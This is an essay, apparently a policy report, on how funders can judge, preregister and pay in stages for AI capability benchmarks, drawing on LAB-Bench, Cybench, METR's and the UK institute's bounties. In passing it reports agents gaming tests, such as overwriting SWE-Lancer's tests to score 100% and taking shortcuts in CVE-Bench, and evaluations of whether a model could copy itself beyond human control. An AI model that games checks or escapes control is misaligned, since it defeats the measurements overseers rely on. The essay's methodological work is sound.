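The two adopted benchmarks from the 2023 call show what a good record can look like. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to build AI systems capable of scientific research, received $2,946,250 over two years in March 2024, according to *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*, published by Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. In July, Stanford received $2,937,000 for a project led by the computer scientist Percy Liang, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Neither record names the benchmark, but FutureHouse produced LAB-Bench and Stanford produced Cybench. Together the two grants made up almost a quarter of the $25 million that the funder granted through the call.

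In the published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only the American institute used these benchmarks. The British institute ran 47 hacking tasks it had chosen itself, 32 of them private, and did not publish its biology findings. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) later published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, and the American biology tests again included LAB-Bench. The American staff valued LAB-Bench because it was public, tested practical laboratory work instead of textbook knowledge, and came with scores from human experts. They could also repeat the original paper's set-up, which let models decline a question, and then try a different set-up.

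The staff still had to do a lot of work. They used five of the eight question sets, gave the model biology software for two of them, and read the records of trial runs to fix common mistakes. The human experts had been allowed to skip questions but the models had not, so the staff gave the humans the credit a random guess would have earned on each skipped question. They also warned that a multiple-choice test gives only a preliminary indication, and that a score at or above the human level calls for other kinds of evidence. On Cybench, the new Claude solved 13 of the 40 tasks (32.5%) within ten attempts, and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%).

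LAB-Bench came out four months after the FutureHouse award, and the American institute had finished running Cybench by 22 October, less than four months after the Stanford award. The funder may have made its decisions some weeks before the official award dates, but both teams had probably done much of the work before the money arrived. That made the grants safer, because an investigator could examine real tasks. It also raises Levine's question about what a grant changes. FutureHouse needed a way to test the AI scientists it was building, so it might have built much of LAB-Bench without the funder's help.

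FutureHouse's record since then is in some ways better evidence than the adoption. Four of LAB-Bench's nine authors worked on its successor, which has more than 1,900 tasks. They admitted the first version's faults and released the new tasks with a harness. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new version than on the old one, so the team had a harder test ready when the field needed it.

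### Adoption is weak evidence of soundness

Zhu and colleagues audited ten benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won academic awards. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring that could accept a wrong result or reject a right one. On the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. It passed because those tasks asked for something impossible and the script only checked that nothing had changed. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. These popular benchmarks had basic errors even though capable, reputable teams built them.

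Even a team that checks its benchmark carefully can miss many faults, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 93 paid professional developers screened the tasks, and the set became one of the most cited measures of coding ability. OpenAI, which had helped create it, later audited 138 of the tasks and found flawed tests in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a detail that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked. The developers missed this because such a fault only shows up when someone submits a valid repair that the test's author did not expect. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after an audit estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken.

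A funder can ask who adopted a benchmark and what they did with it. An AI company that prints a score in a launch announcement may know very little about the tasks. A government tester who reads run records, repairs the set-up and still uses the benchmark on the next model is a much better reference, because they know a good deal about it. Even these testers may miss errors that favour the model, since a suspicious failure attracts more attention than a success.

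Funders can also look at what a team does after it releases a benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) concludes from the troubles of SWE-bench Verified that a single review is not enough over a benchmark's lifetime. A funder can therefore ask whether the team has maintained its earlier benchmarks, and include money for maintenance in the new budget. Funders should not hold a published list of errors against an applicant, because more teams would then keep quiet about their errors. Eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited already came without any acknowledgement of their weaknesses. A team that has corrected 15 tasks is a better choice than one that has corrected none, unless someone has searched the second team's tasks and found no errors.

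### Newcomers and small first grants

Judging by track record favours people who already have one, and the grant process adds to their advantage. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself and only occasionally holds open calls. Renewals that aren't much larger than the previous grant can skip the first stage, and Open Philanthropy said that investigating an organisation it knew well could take a week or less. Relying on existing relationships saves time, but it puts groups that the staff have never met at a disadvantage, however good their ideas are.

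Open calls help newcomers to some extent. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call was open to anyone, including people working independently. It expected to give between $300,000 and $3 million per project, but was willing to give less. A small grant does not necessarily go to a newcomer, though. Open Philanthropy gave ETH Zürich $130,000 for a benchmark of whether AI agents can design attacks that beat published defences, and the project was led by Florian Tramèr, a professor. It also gave $400,000 to an organisation called Straumli for a hacking benchmark led by Paul Bricman.

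A funder could use small first grants more deliberately, to judge teams on direct evidence instead of reputation. For the $400,000 that the software team wants, it could pay ten unknown teams $40,000 each to write four tasks each, then run several models on all 40 tasks and read the records. Four good tasks would show that a team can write clear instructions and working checks, but not that it can manage 40 tasks for 18 months or maintain them afterwards.

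The main burden is staff time. Ten small grants need ten decisions, and at 20 hours each, the applicants would spend 200 hours on investigations. Coefficient Giving saves some of that time by letting certain senior staff recommend small "discretionary" grants without the standard approval. Levine suggested handling many similar small grants by making one larger grant to an organisation that is well placed to choose among them. Both methods depend heavily on the judgement of a few people.

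Newcomers can also build a record without a grant. Zhu and colleagues could audit their ten benchmarks because the developers had released them openly, and anyone with some skill and a modest computing budget can do the same. A student who finds that an agent can pass a third of a famous benchmark's tasks by doing nothing has shown the skepticism that funders should want in an evaluation team.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

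The people who know enough to judge a team have often worked with it. Percy Liang, who led the Stanford project, is also an author of the audit by Zhu and colleagues, as are several staff members of the British institute. Open Philanthropy partly paid for the audit, and Cybench was one of the ten benchmarks it covered. The paper discloses these affiliations and the funding, and it criticises the reporting of all ten benchmarks, so there is no sign that it was lenient towards any of them. But a funder that wants an entirely outside opinion on Stanford's work will need another source. Evaluators can also have ties to the companies whose models they test. *LABBench2* discloses that one of its authors is a scientific consultant to Anthropic, whose models the benchmark tests.

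Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to the communities it funds. Each grant investigator must keep a list of relevant relationships, including relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the other decision-makers about the relationship, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the case. Coefficient Giving also discourages its staff from sitting on grantees' boards and requires them to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse.

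These rules deal well with an investigator whose partner works for the applicant. They are less useful in a field where most people know each other, because the remedy depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available. They also don't cover shared assumptions. An investigator and an applicant who have never met may have learned the subject from the same few people and so miss the same flaw in the test.

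Funders accept some reviewers with ties to applicants because outsiders might not hear about problems that people often discuss only in private, such as broken checks in a team's last benchmark. A better compromise is to divide the job. Specialists in software testing or psychological measurement, who rarely have friends among the applicants, can judge whether the tasks and scoring make sense. They could read the proposal with the names removed, before anyone looks at the team's record. Reviewers who know the teams would then have to explain in writing why a famous team with a weak design should get the money, or why an unknown team with a strong one should not.

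## Asking applicants to preregister

Even a capable team with a sound design often decides what to publish after seeing the scores. It may settle on the prompt that worked best, drop a few tasks that look broken, or leave out a model whose results complicate the conclusion. Each decision can be reasonable, but a funder who reads the finished report cannot tell which ones the team made in advance. If the team deposited a time-stamped plan before the main run, the funder can compare the report with the plan.

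The best argument for requiring a plan is that no check on the finished work can replace it. If applicants offer to release their code instead, other researchers can use it to repeat only the final experiment, as Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, and they learn nothing about the prompts, models and settings that the team tried and abandoned. Even a successful rerun may be misleading. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that the reported set-up may well give a similar answer again, because the researcher chose it for that answer.

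P-hacking is trying different analyses until one passes a test of statistical significance. Thomas and colleagues cite as an example Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, which reported that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the group had frequently sliced and reanalysed its data until an effect appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

### How selective reporting works in an AI evaluation

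Prompts and settings are the easiest things to change. Thomas and colleagues took 100 pairs of food diaries, each covering two consecutive days, and asked models which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in 49 pairs. They asked in 11 ways, varying the wording, the examples in the prompt, the number of pairs per request and the settings that control randomness. Depending on the method, xAI's Grok 4.20 picked the later day in 45% to 58% of its answers. A researcher who wanted to show that a diet had worked between the two days could truthfully report 58%.

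A team can also choose its harness and number of attempts after seeing the scores. Trying four harnesses and describing only the best one can change the main result a great deal, as METR's work on o1-preview suggests. The team can also decide at that point whether to report success per attempt or success at least once in ten attempts.

Excluding tasks is harder to criticise because some tasks are broken. Suppose an agent solves 20 of the 40 software tasks. The team inspects the 20 failures, finds five with ambiguous instructions and removes them, which raises the score from 50% to 57%. Removing the five tasks may be justified, but the team never checked the 20 solved tasks for faults. A rule written in advance could require two engineers to review all 40 tasks without knowing which ones the agent solved.

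A team can also choose which models to compare. Vaccaro notes that a study gives much stronger evidence if it commits to three models and reports all three than if it tests six and reports the three that "worked". She tested anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to make 2,430 versions of one experiment. On her index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above one. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

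Vaccaro was writing about behavioural experiments, and she considers traditional benchmarks less vulnerable because their tasks and metrics are fixed. This is true of a team that runs someone else's benchmark with a standard harness, but less true of teams funded to build new evaluations, since they choose the tasks, the scoring and usually the harness.

### The chance of a false positive in 11 tries

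A false positive is a result that shows an effect where none exists, and researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of one. Suppose a team tries 11 independent configurations, none of which has any real effect. The chance that all 11 correctly show nothing is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%.

If a team tests 14 configurations independently at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive passes one half. To keep that chance to 5% across 11 configurations, the team would have to use a threshold of about 0.45% for each.

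Real configurations are rarely independent, because the same model usually answers the same questions each time. If all 11 always gave the same verdict, the chance would stay at 5%, so the true figure for a typical study is probably between 5% and the figure for independent configurations. A reader can't estimate it without knowing how many configurations the team tried.

The same problem inflates benchmark scores. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of the 40 software tasks, and the team tries 11 prompts that make no difference. Each prompt will produce 20 successes on average, but the best of the 11 will produce about 25. If the team reports only that one, the agent appears to solve 62% of the tasks.

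A fresh run of the winning prompt would expose this kind of luck, since the score would probably fall back towards 20. But sometimes a prompt wins by exploiting a stable quirk of one model, and its score will hold up on every rerun with that model. A funder needs a plan to deal with luck and, ideally, a test on a different model to detect such quirks.

### PREP-Eval, from goals to final report

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure for preregistering an AI evaluation. It adapts a standard process for data-mining projects and has six phases.

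| Phase | What the team writes down | When it deposits the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | The purpose, the system under test, what would count as success, the resources, and a fallback for each risk | Before the run |
| 2. Evaluation design | The methods it considered, the reasons for its choice, and the planned analysis | Before the run |
| 3. Project plan | The stages, resources and expected outputs | Before the run |
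| 4. Data collection | The results of pilots, changes made because of them, model versions, settings and errors | With the final report |
| 5. Data analysis | The planned results, any extra analyses, and the reasons for changes | With the final report |
| 6. Conclusions and review | The findings, their limits, lessons for next time, and every deviation from the plan | With the final report |

In the first phase, the team must state the evaluation's purpose, put its success criteria into numbers, such as an acceptable width for the confidence interval, and write down any expectations about the result that might bias its decisions. In the second, it must give reasons for its choice of tests beyond their popularity. The software team, for example, would have to state before the run that 40 tasks give a margin of error of about 15 points and explain why that is precise enough.

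At the end of the third phase, the team removes sensitive or irrelevant details, such as names and exact dates, from the plan and submits it to a time-stamped repository. The registration can be public or private. Carro and colleagues regard this registration and the final report as the desirable minimum. Teams that want a fuller record can keep every version of the plan in a system such as GitHub.

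Carro and colleagues expect plans to change. A pilot in the fourth phase may reveal a confusing instruction, and early exploration of the data in the fifth may show that a planned statistical test doesn't suit the data. The team can change the plan if it records what it changed and why, and it must list and explain all deviations in the final report. The original plan stays on file so that readers can compare it with the finished work.

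Carro and colleagues tested the procedure on earlier studies, including a 2023 project in which Casper and colleagues searched for prompts that made GPT-3 produce false statements. In the reconstructed plan, the aim was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%, using a diverse set of prompts. The project reached 74%, but many of the prompts concerned a narrow range of political topics, and the plan had no measure of diversity for deciding whether this was a failure. Casper's team had not publicly registered its plan, so outsiders also can't tell whether it chose the 70% threshold before seeing the result.

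Carro and colleagues suggest that the procedure could sometimes serve as requirements for an evaluation contract. A funder could attach the completed first three phases to the grant agreement and treat the sixth phase as a deliverable. But Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive and manage the registrations, and they do not cover in detail how to design a new test when existing ones are inadequate, which is the main task in most of the grants discussed here. They also consider the procedure a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and well-established routine evaluations. They think it is most useful when people will rely on the results as evidence, for instance in an audit or a high-stakes decision.

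### What an AI preregistration must contain

An ordinary preregistration states the hypotheses, the measurements, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. Preregistrations of experiments on AI systems need more details. Vaccaro published templates for them in 2026, as did Thomas and colleagues. The table combines the two.

| Item | What the team fixes in advance |
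|---|---|
| Models | The exact version and access date; for models anyone can download, the exact files and any compression |
| Prompts | The full text, including standing instructions and examples |
| Settings and budget | Randomness settings, maximum length, time limits and number of retries |
| Invalid outputs | What counts as invalid, how often to retry, and how to score what remains |
| AI graders | The grader's version and prompt, and what happens when graders disagree |
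| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the team tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses |
| Future models | Which unreleased models will qualify, and how to choose among them |

The team needs to specify the exact version of each model because a company may change how a model behaves without changing its name. For agents, the team also needs to specify the tools, memory and environment, which Vaccaro lists among the choices researchers can adjust to get a preferred result.

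Rules for handling invalid outputs can decide a study's result. In the food-diary experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the later day in 62.9% of its valid answers under one of the 11 configurations. That corresponds to 39 of 62 answers, so 38 of the 100 were unusable. Counting all the unusable answers as votes for the earlier day would lower the figure to 39%, while counting them as votes for the later day would raise it to 77%. Thomas and colleagues avoided this choice by registering a rule to rerun an invalid answer once, exclude it if it failed again, and discard the model if more than half its answers were invalid.

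The most unusual item in the table is the list of future models. Thomas and colleagues advise researchers to name the model families that qualify and to set measurable conditions, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The description must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. The plan should also cover what happens if a company withdraws a model or launches a new family.

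A team evaluating dangerous abilities should register in advance how it will interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives full credit only if developers state whether they registered their interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Without registration, a company can move the threshold once it knows the score. If Anthropic's experts had written down beforehand which scores would worry them, outsiders could see how often they changed their minds.

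### How a funder can use a registered plan

The simplest approach is for the grant agreement to make the final payment depend on a registration dated before the main run, results for everything the team registered, and a list of deviations. A programme officer could check all three without being an expert. Vaccaro recommends that agencies consider making preregistration a condition of funding for experiments with AI agents, as the US National Institutes of Health does with clinical trial registration. She also suggests adding a section on preregistration to application forms and paying for training, since many machine-learning researchers have never preregistered a study.

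A funder should ask for a registration date earlier than the first run. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, reports that it was registered before its manuscript was posted, and it lists its deviations from the plan in a separate section. But a plan can be registered before a manuscript is posted and still come after the data. If preregistration is a condition of payment, a vague plan would also satisfy it, because nobody has to judge whether the plan is any good.

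A funder can solve that problem by reviewing the plan before it releases the money for the main run. For the software team, this review would best come after it has written the tasks and tried them on one or two models, because until then it does not know what its prompts or scoring rules will be. Reviewers could ask for a stricter exclusion rule or an extra model. Carro and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback also discourages teams from secretly running a study before registering it. If a reviewer requires even a small change, the team's existing results no longer match the approved plan.

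A funder could also work with a journal that offers Registered Reports, a format in which reviewers judge a study before its results exist. The team submits its research question, methods and analysis plan, and revises them in response to the reviews. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the team follows the plan. After the study, reviewers check that the team did so and that the conclusions follow from the data. The funder could accept the journal's approval of the plan as its own review and release the money then. The team would have little reason to inflate its results, because the journal would publish even a disappointing score.

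The main difficulty with this format is speed. Journal reviews often take months, while Thomas and colleagues found that a new major model came out about every two weeks on average. By the time the software team got approval to compare three models, customers might have stopped using them. The team may also struggle to find a suitable journal. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues do not require preregistration, although the NeurIPS conference held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. They describe these and similar initiatives as small, with few submissions.

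### Who asks for it now

Medicine has used preregistration the longest. Medical journals have required authors to register clinical trials since 2005, according to guidance from the Australian Treasury, and economists and other social scientists set up their own registries in the following decade.

Some funders of social research now expect preregistration too. Arnold Ventures' *Strengthening Evidence* (2026), a call for randomised trials of American social programmes, lists a commitment to transparent research among its selection criteria, with preregistration and a public analysis plan before the study starts as examples. It does not say that payment depends on them, and it allows for exceptions to its criteria in general. But it limits selective reporting directly by requiring applicants to name one or two primary outcomes or, if they have more, to explain how they will correct for multiple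 comparisons. An AI funder could copy this by asking for one main score and one main comparison.

Preregistration is not among the published selection criteria of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call, the AI Safety Fund's 2024 call for agent research or Thinking Machines Lab's grants. Schmidt Sciences comes closest by asking what would falsify a claim that an evaluation is reliable. Other AI funders may require preregistration, and these four could include it in unpublished grant agreements. Carro and colleagues report that the British AI Security Institute preregisters evaluations to speed up its work while maintaining quality. The institute also gives grants, so it could ask its grantees to preregister too.

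### Objections and replies

Many evaluation researchers would object that their work is mostly engineering. Nobody can plan how to fix a bug they haven't found. A rigid plan would have prevented the British government testers from repairing the tool that timed out.

Vaccaro replies that teams can plan for some surprises. In her example, a team registers that it will give a model more context if the model gets less than 20% right in a pilot, and switch to harder reserve questions if the model gets more than 90% right. Teams can handle other surprises with amendments. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how the choice of evaluation rules affects rankings, logged 147 amendments to its registered plan, each with a record of how the change was verified. It also disclosed the amendments that affected its hypotheses where they became relevant.

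That log shows that a plan can survive constant revision, but a funder would need many hours to check 147 changes. The changes a team makes after seeing scores matter most, so every entry should state what results the team had already seen. It also makes sense to exempt task writing and require a plan only for the main run and the comparisons the team will publish.

Another worry is that a public plan could leak the test. If the software team published its prompts and task descriptions, AI companies could train on them, and a plan for testing biological weapons knowledge might itself be dangerous. But registration does not have to be public. The Australian Treasury's guidance says evaluators who choose not to use a public registry can time-stamp an analysis plan by emailing it to a third party. A funder could be that third party.

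A team can also prove the date publicly without revealing the plan. It uses a standard program to compute a hash, a short string derived from the file, and publishes the hash on a dated page. Changing even one letter of the plan would produce a different hash, and nobody can practically recover the plan from the hash. Later the team shows the plan to the funder, who checks that it produces the same hash. A short plan should include some random text so that nobody can discover its contents by hashing guesses. The method proves only that the file existed by that date. A team could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal whichever plan suits it best, so the funder should accept only one hash per study.

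The hardest objection is that a team can test configurations in secret, then register one that works as if it were a prediction. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their pilots and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. She admits that researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. These requirements probably work better on careless teams than on dishonest ones.

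Thomas and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard, registering a study before the model it will test is released. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it, and run the final test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released their test model, Grok 4.20, six days later. In their tests, most configurations that had produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. A researcher who registered on a random day in the period they studied would have waited an average of 14.5 days for an eligible model.

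This safeguard suits studies of methods better than tests of a particular model. The software team can check on the next model whether a certain harness helps agents solve more tasks, but a government that wants to know whether a specific model can hack into a power station cannot find out by testing its successor. A prediction may also fail because the new model is different, so a failure does not prove that the team cheated. Because some evaluators get access to models before release, a funder should require the team to declare, when it registers, that it has not used the test model in any form.

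Finally, preregistration takes time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge that researchers in other fields reported that it added stress and lengthened their projects, though those researchers still recommended it. Some economists doubt that it is worth the trouble for AI. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who could not see the benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". She replies that the low cost is the reason to require preregistration, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions of an experiment in an afternoon.

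Her argument is strongest for cheap tests. If each of the 40 software tasks cost $1,000 to run, trying 11 configurations on all of them would cost $440,000, more than the whole grant. The team could still try configurations on a few tasks and rescore the same run records under different rules almost for free. For expensive evaluations, the exclusion and scoring rules are therefore the part of the plan a funder should insist on.

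## Paying in stages against a written standard

Many faults in an evaluation appear only when somebody runs it, as the British government testers learned from their faulty tool. A funder that buys 40 software tasks in one payment of $400,000 will probably learn about such faults after it has spent the money. If it first buys three tasks for $30,000, runs them and reads the records, it can find many of the faults while it still holds the other $370,000.

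Paying in stages can save a lot of money. In a hypothetical example, a funder backs ten teams at $400,000 each, and four of them will produce tasks that don't work. Paying everyone in full costs $4 million and yields six sound benchmarks, at about $667,000 each. If the funder instead pays each team $40,000 first, and a check on the early tasks exposes three of the four weak teams, it pays the other $360,000 only to the remaining seven. The total is $2.92 million, or about $487,000 for each sound benchmark, which leaves $1.08 million for other applicants. The saving grows with the share of weak teams, so staging helps most when a funder is bad at judging designs and people in advance.

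Staged payment works only as well as the written standard it is tied to, because the funder and the team both need to know beforehand what counts as passing. Otherwise the funder can turn down good work because its priorities have changed, or accept bad work because the grant investigator has come to like the team.

### The British bounty of 2024

The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), tried this in late 2024. It offered a bounty, a payment for work that meets published terms, for evaluations of autonomous AI agents. Among other abilities, it wanted to test whether a system could copy itself across the internet, which might put it beyond human control. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds that improve agents' planning and coding, so that its own tests would not understate what a model can do.

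Applicants first submitted a design, for which the institute paid nothing, and a member of its technical staff reviewed each one. The institute extended the deadline from 30 November to 14 December because interest was higher than expected, and feedback was due by 19 January 2025. Applicants who passed received £2,000 for computing costs and agreed a delivery date no later than 15 March. Staff commented on work in progress and could introduce applicants with similar ideas to each other.

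The institute made the main payment only when a finished evaluation met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and could pay more for exceptional tasks. If the lower rate went with the smaller payment, that implies roughly 30 hours of work for the cheapest tasks and 75 for the most expensive.

These terms put most of the risk on the developer. If a £9,000 task failed the final review, the institute lost £2,000 and some staff time, while the developer had worked for perhaps 60 hours unpaid. The £2,000 was also modest for long tasks, which are expensive to run. The institute reduced the risk by reviewing the design first, commenting during the build and trying to tell developers early how likely they were to win the bounty.

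### What the institute's standard required

Developers could read the technical terms of acceptance in advance. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, listed the requirements for every submission and, separately, their recommendations. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the output. A canary string is a unique run of random characters that developers put in a file. If a model can later repeat the string, its training data probably included that file or a copy of it. Pinning software means fixing the exact version that the evaluation uses.

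| Item | Status | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, a set file layout and automatic code checks | Required | Code that other testers cannot run or maintain | A well-built test of the wrong ability |
| Fully automatic scoring | Required | Scores that depend on who does the grading | Correct answers that the scoring code does not expect |
| A log of a person or frontier model completing at least one sample, or one in each category | Required | Tasks that nobody can complete | Faults in all the other samples |
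| A run on a frontier model, with a manual check of the logs | Required | Connection errors and broken tools | Ambiguity that looks like a failure by the model |
| Unit tests for custom tools and scoring code | Required | Mistakes the developer thought to test for | Mistakes the developer did not imagine |
| Canary string | Required | Training on the original files | Training on reworded tasks, or on copies without the string |
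| Pinned software versions | Among the recommendations, though partly worded as a "must" | Scores that shift because a software library changed | Changes to the model itself |
| Difficulty likely to last 12 to 24 months | Recommended | Tests that are already close to saturation | Unexpectedly fast progress |
| One ability per evaluation, with no needless obstacles | Recommended | Low scores caused by something irrelevant, such as a strict answer format | A clean test of an unimportant ability |
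| Advice from an expert on how they would do the task | Recommended | Artificial methods and wrong estimates of difficulty | Errors that the expert shares |

The required items are mostly about engineering, while the recommended ones, such as difficulty and expert advice, have much more to do with construct validity. This is probably because a program can check whether a file exists or a unit test passes, but a person has to judge whether a task measures one ability cleanly. A funder that copied only the required list would get tidy code but very little assurance about what the scores mean.

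Of the required items, the completion log comes closest to testing quality, but it is a weak test because the developer chooses the sample. Suppose four of the 40 software tasks are broken and the team treats each of its eight programs as a category. It can submit eight logs from working tasks, and the reviewer will never see the broken ones. If the reviewer instead picked eight tasks at random and asked for proof that someone could complete them, the sample would include at least one broken task about 61% of the time. If 12 tasks were broken, close to the share that OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, the figure would be 96%. Letting the reviewer choose costs the funder nothing, though the team has to be ready to provide proof for any of its tasks.

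A completion by a model is also weaker evidence than one by a person. The model may have found a shortcut, as agents did in CVE-Bench, and unless someone reads the log closely, it will be accepted as proof that the task works. The two rules also conflict somewhat, since a task that a frontier model can already complete is less likely to stay hard for two years. For the hardest tasks, the completion has to come from a person.

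After the automatic checks passed, the developer invited a reviewer from the institute to inspect the code. Once the reviewer approved it, the institute moved the evaluation to its own private collection and took over maintenance, so it also required a file explaining how to maintain the evaluation.

### METR's bounty

METR, which helped the institute with its bounty, had announced its own on 16 December 2023, with the work divided into smaller pieces. Under the terms in METR's *Bounty*, an idea that METR turned into a full specification earned its author a one-in-ten chance of $200. A good specification, which set out the environment, prompt, steps, scoring and time a person would need, earned $200. A working task earned three times the cost of hiring someone to do it, plus a bonus for features such as relevance to a threat. A task that would take an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour had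 a base price of $3,000 and could earn $4,500. METR told developers the price when it approved their specification, so they knew what they could earn before they did most of the work.

METR considered quality assurance the main difficulty in judging tasks. It worried that an agent might succeed or fail for reasons the author had not foreseen, such as a scoring bug, a missing file, misleading instructions or an accidental shortcut. It therefore usually paid only if someone other than the author had attempted the task. METR's *Quality Assurance* guide asked for a tester who was fairly skilled in the field, knew nothing about the solution and had the same resources as an agent. The tester kept a timed log of progress and answered review questions at the end.

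This check is stricter than the British one because it covers every task, not one sample per category, and a model cannot replace the human tester. It is also expensive. If a task pays $3,000 and the tester charges $100 an hour, ten hours of testing costs $1,000, which leaves enough to pay the author at the same rate for 20 hours of writing, debugging and documenting the task. METR allowed cheaper checks in some cases. For very long tasks, the tester could read the instructions, explore the files, describe an approach and work through the problem with hints. For a task that had already worked well elsewhere, such as a homework assignment, the author could submit an invalid answer, a partly correct one and the best available one, and confirm that each got the right score. Submitting an invalid answer is well worth copying, because it might have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks,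 many of which an agent passed by doing nothing.

METR and the British institute also disagreed about grading. The institute insisted on automatic scoring. METR generally preferred automatic scoring, but favored reliable rules for human graders over an unreliable scoring program.

METR later offered at least $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need to complete a task. It could pay less for repeated steps and for parts that nobody had tested, and it did not count time spent waiting for a computer. Paying by task length rewards difficult tasks but also tempts developers to pad them, which may be why METR made the time estimates itself. The British institute tied its payments partly to development time. Funders can't easily observe development time, and paying for it rewards slow work. A fixed price agreed with the specification avoids the problems of both measures.

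METR had paid out more than $100,000 when it closed the scheme to new submissions on 18 November 2024. At $300 an hour, $100,000 would buy about 33 ten-hour tasks, or fewer if some of it went on bonuses and specifications. METR gave no reason for the closure in *Pausing the Bounty*, but it invited people who still wanted to build tasks to ask about contract work. It may have found that checking tasks from strangers took too much staff time and that training a few contractors was easier. METR had also used the bounty to find people to hire, so the contacts it made may have been part of the scheme's value.

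Human checking remained expensive when METR organised it more formally. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR drew on about 460 attempts by professionals, who worked in the same environment as the agents. Software recorded their screens and voices to deter cheating. METR kept 286 attempts after removing those that failed, those on tasks outside the study, and those with problems such as the use of banned AI tools.

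### Grants and contracts in stages

A bounty suits a task that one person can build in a few weeks. A university team with salaries to pay needs money at the start, so a foundation can fund it with yearly grants instead. Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects as a series of one-year gifts or grants. It expects to continue funding but does not guarantee it. Each renewal depends on the project's progress towards the goals in its proposal, as reported in an annual narrative and financial report.

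This gives the funder a chance each year to stop paying, but the applicants wrote the standard themselves. The funder can check a promise of "40 tasks, each completed by an outside engineer," but a team that promised to "advance the science of evaluation" will pass almost any review. A detailed acceptance standard also fits more naturally into a grant than a gift, though universities find gifts less work. At Schmidt Sciences, a gift comes with a simple letter, while a grant comes with a signed agreement that includes the usual contract terms.

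Annual funding can also make hiring harder. Some universities cannot advertise a postdoctoral job until they have the money for the whole appointment, and in France the law can require this. Schmidt Sciences is willing to pay several years in advance for such posts if the university supplies evidence, but it then gives up the option to stop funding that part of the budget each year.

In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the British science ministry, DSIT, announced a £5 million contract with the research organisation Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations to support the AI Security Institute. The ministry received 18 tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. Quality counted for 70% of the decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%. If each criterion were marked out of 100, a 10-mark lead on quality would add seven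 points to a bid's overall score, the same as a 35-mark lead on price.

The weights favour quality over price, which makes sense when a bad evaluation could mislead ministers. But reviewers mark the quality of a tender, which is written before the work starts, so they have the same difficulty as a foundation reading a proposal. DSIT did not say in the notice whether it would pay in stages. To protect itself against poor work after a good tender, a ministry would have to put acceptance terms in the contract.

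### Standards a funder could adopt now

The most recent official guidance comes from two documents. NIST, the American standards agency, released a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. In July, the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, which builds on the NIST draft and adds detail for outside evaluators. The network includes the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

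Funders could use much of the network's advice as conditions for payment. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before running anything, explain why the chosen tasks measure it, and compare the test with existing ones. They should number each version of the code, start with small runs to catch bugs, keep complete logs, and record the model version, provider and every setting. If an AI model does the grading, they should check a representative sample of its decisions against human ones.

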